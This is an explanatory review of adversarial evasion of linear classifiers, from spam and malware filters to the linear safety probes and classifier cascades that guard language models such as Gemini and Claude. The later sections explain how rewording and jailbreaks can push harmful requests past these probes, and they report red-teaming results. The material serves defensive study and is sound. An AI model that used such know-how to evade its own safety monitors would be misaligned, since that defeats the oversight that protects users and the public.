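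The limits also changed what the attacker had to do. Against the standard SVM, the attacker mostly added features, which is easy because an app can contain code that never runs. The most frequent addition was a call that reads the text of an SMS. This call had 0.25% of the total weight, 25 times the share it would have if all weights were equal. The tuning gave Sec-SVM a tighter limit on weights for harmless features than on weights for malicious ones, so additions achieved less and the attacker turned to removing features. Removal is much harder because an app stops working if it loses a permission it needs, and one mistake in hiding a system call can make Android close the app.

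A simpler method gave part of the benefit. Demontis and colleagues trained 50 SVMs, each on a random half of the features and 80% of the training apps, and averaged their weights. The result is still one linear classifier and runs just as fast. Its largest weight was about 1. It had the highest detection rate of all when there was no attack, over 96%, but was less robust to attack than Sec-SVM.

Spreading weight evenly across features can't help once the attacker has changed so many that the malicious app has the same feature list as a harmless one, because no classifier can then tell them apart. The researchers suggest giving more weight to features that are hard to fake, but they doubt that anyone can identify these reliably. They tried using only the items an app must declare openly, such as its permissions, but the classifier then performed significantly worse when it wasn't under attack.

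### Anticipating the attacker's reply

Robust training assumes an attacker who uses his whole budget to do as much damage as possible. Real spammers want to sell something, and in 2004 Dalvi and colleagues designed a defense based on that motive. It assumes that a spammer edits a message only if its delivery is worth more to him than the cost of the cheapest edits that would evade the filter.

Suppose the toy filter's spammer loses 1 for each edit and gains 4 for each delivered message. He adds "meeting" three times to his message with two copies of "free" and three of "winner", which brings the score to exactly 1. He would not edit a message that needed five edits. The filter's designer can predict this. Honest people rarely write messages with two copies of "free", three of "winner" and three of "meeting", so the designer should flag that combination even though its score is not above the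 threshold. The designer can still allow an ordinary message with one "winner", which also scores 1.

Dalvi and colleagues compute how common each message would be after spammers had made their best edits to a whole population of spam, then use these frequencies in place of the original ones. In their experiments, the adjusted filter could greatly outperform ordinary naive Bayes.

The calculation assumes that the designer knows the spammer's costs, and that the spammer knows every probability in the original filter and expects to face that filter. If he learns about the adjustment, he can add a fourth "meeting", and the designer has to calculate again.

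One could look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Finding one is generally infeasible because there are too many possible classifiers. A classifier on n yes-or-no features assigns one of two labels to each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 256 possible classifiers for three features and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies games in which the designer and the attacker choose at the same time. These games are more tractable when the costs have a convenient mathematical form.

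The attacker usually moves after the designer. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) point out in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that the designer's guarantees from a simultaneous game no longer hold once the attacker can probe the filter. They propose a Stackelberg game instead, in which the designer commits to the weights and the attacker observes them before replying. The designer therefore chooses the weights for which the attacker's best reply does the least harm.

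This means solving one optimization problem inside another, which is NP-hard even when both are linear. Brückner and Scheffer make it manageable by giving the attacker a penalty that grows with the square of the ℓ2 distance. The attacker then does best by moving each input along the weight vector, as in the ℓ2 attack, and stopping where a further step would add more to the penalty than it gains.

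This gives a different penalty from a fixed budget. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for each unit he lowers the score and loses 12.5s² for a move of length s. Against the weights (3, 4), which have length 5, he moves 0.2 and lowers the score by 1. If the designer doubles the weights, he moves 0.4 and lowers the score by 4. With a fixed budget, doubling the weights would only have doubled the reduction in score. Large weights are more dangerous here because they also make longer moves worthwhile.

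The method needs features that can take any value, so it doesn't cover features that record only whether a word is present. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) solves the Stackelberg game for binary features with integer programming. It also lets the attacker swap one feature for an equivalent one, such as a word for its synonym. The swap counts as two changes under a norm but takes a spammer almost no effort, and it makes a filter that gives weight to only one of the two words easy to evade.

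Because the exact solution is slow, Li and Vorobeychik also propose a loop. The designer attacks the current classifier, adds the evading inputs to the training data, retrains, and repeats until the attack produces nothing new. The data then include the attacker's replies to the final classifier as well as to the earlier ones. Since no loss is negative, the total training loss is at least as large as the loss the attacker can cause on those examples, so training lowers an upper bound on that loss. In tests on spam and handwritten digits, the loop did nearly as well as the exact method. They argue that retraining only once offers no significant robustness, which fits the results with good-word lists, where retrained filters recovered only against the old lists.

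### The price in accuracy and data

Take two equally common Gaussian classes with means 4σ apart in the direction of the weights, and an attacker with a budget of 1σ who changes only harmful inputs. By the half-budget rule, the designer should move the boundary 0.5σ toward the harmless class:

| Boundary | False positives | Missed, no attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16% |
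| Moved by 0.5σ | 6.7% | 0.6% | 6.7% |

The average error falls from 9.1% to 6.7% under attack, but when there is no attack it rises from 2.3% to 3.7% and the filter blocks three times as much legitimate mail. Few email providers would accept that trade-off, so in practice the operator has to gain the extra margin by changing the weights.

When some features carry more evidence than others, evening out the weights makes the classifier miss more harmful inputs in the absence of an attack. Suppose the harmful mean is at (3σ, σ), the harmless mean is at (−3σ, −σ), and the threshold is 0. Without an attack, the best weights are (3, 1), which miss 0.08% of harmful inputs, while equal weights miss 0.23%. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 3σ raises these figures to 38% and 24%. Equal weights therefore miss slightly more harmful inputs in ordinary use but 14 percentage points fewer under attack, which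 is a good trade-off if attacks are common. Sec-SVM's small loss of detection reflects the same trade-off.

Robust classifiers can also need more training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a lower bound on the error under attack for the hardest data sets. To keep this bound constant, the amount of training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, so 10,000 features require 100 times as much data as 100 features.

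The Gaussian model with 10,000 features shows a milder version of the same effect. There, ideal weights give an average margin of 3σ, and weights estimated from limited data give less:

| Training examples | Missed, no attack | Missed, ℓ2 budget of 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0.13% | 16% |

Collecting the last 9,000 examples cuts the filter's miss rate under attack by more than half. A designer who looks only at unmodified inputs would see little reason to collect them, since the filter already catches 98% of the harmful inputs without them.

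### Hidden scores and random decisions

The simplest way to limit what an attacker learns is to return only a label. As the comparison of probing methods showed, this hinders the attacker little when they have few queries and somewhat more when they have about one query per feature. Rounding the scores is an even weaker defence, because a rounded score changes abruptly at fixed values. Each of these values acts as another boundary, parallel to the real one, that the attacker can locate by binary search.

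Returning scores also undermines any penalty for suspicious queries. A linear classifier applies the same weights to every input, so an attacker who gets scores for harmless messages can measure the weights without sending anything the filter would flag. An operator who relies on penalties should therefore not return scores for allowed inputs.

Random errors in the labels slow an attacker down less than one might expect. Suppose the filter gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, with a fresh random choice for each query. An attacker who submits each message five times and takes the majority answer is wrong only 0.9% of the time. He needs five times as many queries, but every legitimate user loses a tenth of their mail.

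A defender can also keep two or more reasonable classifiers and pick one at random for each input. This makes the system harder to copy, but its effect on the margin is mixed. Suppose one rule flags inputs with a > 0, the other flags inputs with b > 0, and the attacker starts from (a, b) = (1, 1). Lowering a by 1 gets the attacker through half the time. Getting through every time requires lowering b by 1 as well, for a total ℓ1 change of 2. If the defender instead averages the two rules, the combined rule flags inputs with a/2 + b/2 > 0. Its ℓ1 margin is also 2, but a change of 1 never succeeds.

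In general, an input that gets past both rules also gets past their average, and an input that gets past the average gets past at least one of the rules. Compared with averaging, choosing a rule at random can therefore increase the change an attacker needs to succeed every time, but it can also reduce the change needed to succeed some of the time. Random choice suits an operator whose attackers can't risk a single failure. It is less suitable against a spammer who sends ten million messages and still benefits if only half of them arrive.

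### Rate limits and the price of a flagged query

Researchers usually judge label-only attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for any system meant to catch harmful content. Uploading a harmless picture to a social network costs almost nothing, and Facebook lets users add 1,000 images to an album at once. Uploading one that the filter flags can get the account suspended. They propose this measure instead:

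cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

To see how existing attacks do by this measure, they ran several of them against an image-recognition network, treating the image's original class as the flagged one. The attacks stopped at a set size of change, and the table gives the median number of queries:

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
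| Boundary | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Suppose the operator bans an account after ten flagged queries and a new account costs $1. Each flag then costs the attacker 10 cents, on top of a base cost of a hundredth of a cent per query. An attacker using the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump would pay about $95 for flags and 18 cents for everything else. Halving the unflagged queries would save about 4 cents.

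Debenedetti and colleagues then modified the attacks to avoid flags, which cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The modified OPT made fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump, although both make fewer queries in total. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the modified RayS made 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

Some of these reductions in flagged queries require far more unflagged ones. The modified RayS needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries, which most attackers could manage. The modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as harmful to the attacker as an unflagged one. A limit on total queries would stop such an attack sooner than a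 penalty for flags, so the two measures work better together than separately.

These experiments all attacked neural networks, but the same calculation applies to linear filters. Lowd and Meek's quick search for good words took 3,083 queries against naive Bayes, and the filter flagged most of them because most words didn't get the test message through. If accounts were banned after ten flags, the spammer would have needed up to about 300 accounts to build the word list. With a limit of 100 messages a day instead, the search would have taken a month with one account or a day with 31.

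Both measures work only if the operator can tell who is querying the classifier. Spammers can buy accounts in bulk, and someone testing messages on his own mailbox may never trigger a penalty. Drebin runs on the user's phone, where an attacker can test as many apps as he likes unnoticed and can probably extract the weights from the software.

### What secrecy protects

Keeping the weights secret protects a filter for a while, because an attacker whose estimate of the weights is poorly aligned with the true ones needs a larger change to evade the filter than one who knows them. Demontis and colleagues rely on this when they discuss the weaknesses of Sec-SVM, and recommend frequent retraining and varied sources of training data to keep attackers from learning too much.

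Making a filter harder to learn about adds work for the attacker only once, whereas a wider margin adds work to every message. Lowd and Meek's quick list for the maximum entropy filter took 4,262 queries to find, and the median spam then needed 20 added words. Over a campaign of ten million messages, that is about one query for every 2,300 messages. Doubling the number of queries would therefore hardly affect the spammer, while doubling the margin would force him to add about 40 words to each message instead of 20.

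Retraining forces an attacker to learn the weights again only if it changes them substantially. In the Gaussian model with 10,000 features, two classifiers trained on separate sets of 10,000 examples have an alignment of 0.90, so an attack designed for the old weights needs only an 11% larger change to have the same effect on the new ones. Retraining works much better when the new data include the attacks, as it did against the good-word lists.

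In the experiment on handwritten 8s and 9s, the strongly regularized SVM's weights were easier to guess than those of the weakly regularized SVM. It still made fewer errors at an ℓ2 budget of 1, whether or not the attacker knew the weights.

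## Linear safety classifiers inside language models

The margin formulas hold exactly for a linear probe only if the attacker can edit the model's activations directly. An outsider can change only the text, and the network determines how far each change moves the activations.

### How a probe scores text

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. To build a probe, a designer collects these lists for labelled harmful and harmless texts and fits a linear classifier to them, usually by logistic regression. If a new text scores above a set threshold, the operator can block the answer or send the text to a classifier that uses more compute.

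Probes are attractive because they add very little computation. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per weight. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that uses every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

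### How a change of wording reaches the score

Suppose first that an attacker could change a text gradually, as if one word could blend into another. A small change δ would change the activations by about Jδ, where J is the network's local derivative, a table of how fast each activation changes with each direction of rewording. The probe's score would then change by about w·(Jδ), which equals (Jᵀw)·δ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. For the attacker, the probe therefore acts like a linear classifier on the text with weights Jᵀw instead of w.

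If a probe applies the rule 3a + 4b > 10 to activations a and b, an input at (2, 2) scores 4 above the threshold. One unit of rewording in direction u changes a by 2, and one unit in direction v changes b by 0.5. The effective weights are 3 × 2 = 6 on u and 4 × 0.5 = 2 on v. Although b has the larger weight in the probe, rewording changes it much less than a, so the attacker should mostly use u. The ℓ2 margin is 4/√(6² + 2²), or about 0.63 units of rewording.

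A rewording is no use to the attacker if it turns a harmful request into a harmless one, so the budget should measure the change in meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, do this with a second language model, which represents texts of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers. Their condition for changing a decision gives

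margin = (w·x − T) / √(wᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀw)

where B records how strongly each direction of rewording changes the second model's representation. If one unit in any direction counts as the same change in meaning, B drops out and the denominator becomes ‖Jᵀw‖₂. This is the ordinary ℓ2 formula with the effective weights.

If a unit of u changes the meaning three times as much as a unit of v, the denominator becomes √(6²/3² + 2²), about 2.83, and the margin rises to 1.41. The best attack now moves 0.33 along u and 1 along v, because u lowers the score faster but also changes the meaning more. The result depends on how well the second model measures meaning. If it measures no change along some direction that lowers the score, the formula gives a margin of zero.

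As with other attacks on neural networks, the formula is only a local approximation, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that its error can grow with the square of the budget. Text also changes in discrete steps, since a writer either replaces a word or keeps it, and each replacement changes many activations at once. If no available rewording lies close to the best direction, the true margin is larger than the formula suggests, but curvature in the network can also make the margin smaller.

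Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that when a tester tries many rewordings, success and failure aren't equally informative. One rewording that keeps the meaning and changes the decision proves that the input is vulnerable. If a search fails on all of 300 inputs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this search would succeed on at most about 1% of similar inputs, but a better search might succeed on many more. Covering ten independent directions of rewording at intervals of a tenth of the budget takes roughly 10¹⁰ candidates, while someone who knows the effective weights needs to check only about ten points along one line.

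Their theory applies to any linear classifier on top of a network, but they developed it for classifying the sentiment of financial news, not for safety.

Attackers may also be limited in how much they can distort a request, because distortion can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

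### Knowing the model and knowing the probe

For a spam filter, white-box access means knowing one set of weights. Here there are two sets, which gives four cases:

| | Probe weights known | Probe weights secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Model weights known** | The attacker can compute Jᵀw for any text, but still has to find real wording that uses it | The attacker can compute activations and J, and can train a substitute probe |
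| **Model weights secret** | The attacker knows which activations matter, but not which words move them | The attacker learns only from the service's answers |

Knowing the weights of both the model and the probe is the closest equivalent to white-box access. Researchers have shown that gradient access to both is enough to defeat such probes.

If only the probe is secret, a substitute can help the attacker for the same reasons as with spam filters and malware detectors, but how much it helps depends on the alignment between the two sets of effective weights. Suppose the probe has weights (3, 4) and the substitute has weights (1, 8), so their alignment is 0.87. In the network above, their effective weights are (6, 2) and (2, 4), and the alignment falls to 0.71. A different network could raise the alignment instead.

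This case matters mainly when a company offers a publicly available model as a service and adds its own probe, because people who run the model on their own computers face no probe unless they install one.

Vendors of commercial models normally keep both sets of weights secret. An attacker learns less from a refusal than from a spam filter's label, because the refusal may come from the probe, another classifier or the model's own training.

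### The Gemini probes and long inputs

Two companies published detailed accounts of probes for deployed models in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and write that their findings informed the probes then in use in Gemini.

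Only the simplest of Kramár and colleagues' designs is strictly linear. It computes a linear score, w·x, for every token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. A second design uses the same scores but keeps a running average that favors recent tokens, and takes its highest value. Each running average is linear in the activations, but taking the maximum makes the final score nonlinear. The attention probe first passes the activations through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token. The design they selected for further tests computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

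They trained the probes in the table on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. They chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The last row shows a prompted classifier, their term for a language model given written instructions to classify the prompt.

| Classifier | Harmless coding requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
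|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The strictly linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 500 that make up a harmful request score an average of 4 above the threshold while the rest average 1 below it. The mean for the whole prompt is then 0.997 below the threshold, compared with 1 below without the request. The linear spam filters had the same weakness.

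Taking a maximum avoids the problem, much as judging parts of a message separately did for spam, but it gives a long harmless prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 59% of the time. The linear probe using the highest running average flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe flagged 1% and 11%, but it missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 5% for the linear probe.

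Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

The last column of the table comes from a test that Kramár and colleagues call adaptive. A language model rewrote each short attack, and an automatic check confirmed that the answer was still harmful. Across all 16 classifiers they tested, the miss rate ranged from 4% to 51%. The two probes with the lowest miss rates also flagged 14% and 44% of long harmless prompts, and every other classifier missed more than 20% of the attacks.

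This test was only weakly adaptive, because the rewriting model made one attempt and didn't see the probe's output. A persistent attacker should do at least as well. Thin linear margins can't fully explain the failures, because the prompted classifiers had trouble too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also cite evidence that attackers who know how a defense works can get past most existing guardrails of any kind.

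They recommend using the probe in a cascade with a prompted classifier. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had the lowest overall error when it sent Flash about 8% of prompts. A cascade could do better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap for most of these settings, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

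### A probe as the first stage at Anthropic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to detect harmful content according to a written set of rules. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version that adds a linear probe. Unlike the Gemini probes, this version also monitors the model's answer as the model writes it. The tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

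The probe scores each token with a weighted sum of the activations from every layer, then takes a running average of the scores. Each running average is a linear classifier of the activations so far, and the system acts if any of them exceeds the threshold. The activations it allows therefore form a convex set, and an attacker has to lower every average that exceeds the threshold.

Training such a probe is awkward because it scores individual tokens, while the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later become harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning toward 50%, since one of the two exchanges is labeled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give most of the weight in training to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, and average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't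 cause a flag. Removing either change made the probe worse.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak earlier systems. At a threshold where it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than one separate classifier and almost as well as another three times the size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either of them.

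A limit as strict as a 0.1% refusal rate leaves little margin unless the classes are well separated. For Gaussian classes, catching 98.6% of attacks at that limit requires means about 5.3σ apart. But the people who wrote these attacks were not targeting this probe, so the test measures how well it recognizes existing jailbreaks, not how much someone would have to change one to evade it.

In the production system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, as a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system normally scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole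 system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier checking every exchange.

The cascade also gives the probe a wider margin, because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to some extra computation. In the earlier example with Gaussian classes 4σ apart, letting the probe flag 5.5% of harmless traffic instead of 0.1% raises the average margin from 0.91σ to 2.4σ. An attacker who can shift inputs by up to 1σ then gets 8% of harmful inputs past the first stage instead of 54%.

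In a cascade, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe fails to escalate 1% of attacks and the second classifier misses 3% of those it receives, the cascade misses about 4%. If both classifiers checked every exchange and either could block it, they would miss only 0.03% of attacks, assuming their errors were independent, but they would use far more compute and refuse more harmless requests.

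People paid to attack the production system spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. That is a rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. The improvement is plausible, but even at the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one such vulnerability about 12% of the time.

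### Separation on broader kinds of harm

Weapons of mass destruction are a narrow subject, far from what most ordinary conversations are about. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested probes in nine models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on seven public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the collections include harmless prompts chosen to look harmful.

The best probe on a single layer had an average ROC-AUC of 0.94. This is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 3%, the probe caught only 56% of harmful prompts, and at 5% it caught 69%. Combining linear scores from every layer raised these figures to 64% and 75%.

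Both single-layer figures correspond to Gaussian classes about 2.1σ apart, compared with 5.3σ for the weapons probe. The two studies used different models, training data and attacks, so the comparison is rough. Much of the difference probably comes from the harmless inputs, because a false-positive limit is easier to meet on everyday chat than on prompts chosen to be confusing.

Sim and Park also trained on six collections and tested on the seventh. For the three hardest collections, the change of source alone, without any attacker, reduced the separation between harmful and harmless prompts from 2.8 standard deviations in training to 0.85 on the new prompts. In the Gaussian model, a classifier with 5% false positives would then catch 21% of harmful prompts instead of 88%.

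A simpler probe, which scores prompts along the line between the average harmful and average harmless activations, lost much less separation, dropping only from 1.06 to 0.95. Fitted weights can pick up chance features of the training data, as the weakly regularized SVMs did with handwritten digits. Class averages are less sensitive to such features but don't separate the training data as well.

### Drift without an attacker

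The activations can also change while the prompts stay the same, because retraining a language model alters its internal representations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They took the last token's activations from two small Qwen models, scaled each activation vector to length 1 and trained a logistic regression on them to detect toxic comments. They then added random noise to the test data and left the classifier unchanged.

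With noise of σ = 0.02, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%. An operator who monitored only confidence could therefore miss the failure. Logistic regression gives high confidence whenever a score is far from the threshold, and noise can move a score to the wrong side and leave it just as far from the threshold.

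Sahoo and colleagues describe this drift as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula gives about 31°. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 features, so its length is 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, and it is added to a vector of length 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tiny changes destroy a probe.

They also report a similar collapse when the drift adds the same vector to every input. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should shift all the scores by almost the same amount and leave the ranking, and so the ROC-AUC, nearly unchanged. They didn't measure a real model update, and they list the size of drift in practice as unknown. Their advice to retrain and retest a probe with every new version of the model is still sensible, because the old weights may not suit the new activations.

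Drift and attacks move activations in different directions. Random noise of length 0.6 typically has a component of only 0.02 along the probe's weights, so an attacker who could edit the activations could have the same effect on the score with a change of length 0.02. Retraining the probe after an update corrects for drift because the new activations don't change in response, but an attacker can adapt to the retrained probe.

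### Verifying a region of activations

Testing shows only how a classifier treats the inputs tested. In May 2026, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to prove in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that a guardrail flags every point in a region of activations. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked only the last, linear step of each.

Researchers collected the activations of 10,000 harmful texts and drew boxes around them. The lowest score in a box is easy to find because it lies at the corner that an ℓ∞ attack with a separate limit for each feature would reach. If that corner scores above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

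Every box failed, but some of the texts used to build the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the main thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. Any box that contains a text the classifier already misses will fail, whatever the margins of the other texts.

Boxes with many dimensions are also a very strict test. Suppose a box extends three standard deviations both ways in each of 768 independent directions, and the weights vary in size like Gaussian random numbers. The score at the box's worst corner is then about 66 standard deviations below the score at its center. Real text may never produce activations near that corner, and Kezins and colleagues note that they can't turn such a point back into text.

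The second method, which is more informative, fits Gaussian distributions to the harmful activations and calculates the share above the threshold, as in the earlier formula for the miss rate with no attack. The shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. If a single Gaussian described BERT's harmful texts, their average would lie only 0.13σ above the threshold, so even a tiny attack budget would exceed the margin of some flagged texts.

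The Gaussian fit is doubtful, though. On 100 separate harmful texts, BERT caught 86 and Llama caught all 100. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's calculated share to 100%, but it then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

### A lone probe or one layer of several

On this evidence, a linear probe shouldn't be the only safeguard. Some probes missed most attacks when the length or source of the prompts changed, even though nobody had designed those prompts to evade them. A probe also applies the same weights to every user, so an attacker who finds a weakness may be able to reuse it repeatedly. Probes also have no reliable defense against an attacker with gradient access.

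The case for using a probe alongside other safeguards is stronger, especially when the company keeps the probe's and the model's weights secret and can penalize accounts for flagged queries. The attacker then has to find a rewording that gets past both the probe and the model's own training and still produces a useful answer. The red-teaming at Anthropic is the best evidence here, because people attacked the whole system instead of replaying old prompts. It covers one subject and mostly attackers without the weights, so it provides little evidence about a model whose weights are public or have leaked.

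A second safeguard adds more protection when it misses different attacks from the first. The selected Gemini probe missed 42% of rewritten attacks and prompted Flash missed 21%. Suppose either classifier could block a prompt. About 9% of these attacks would get past both if their misses were independent. If the probe missed everything Flash missed, 21% would get through, the same as with Flash alone. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of their probe and a separate classifier than between those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, although the probe added almost no computation.
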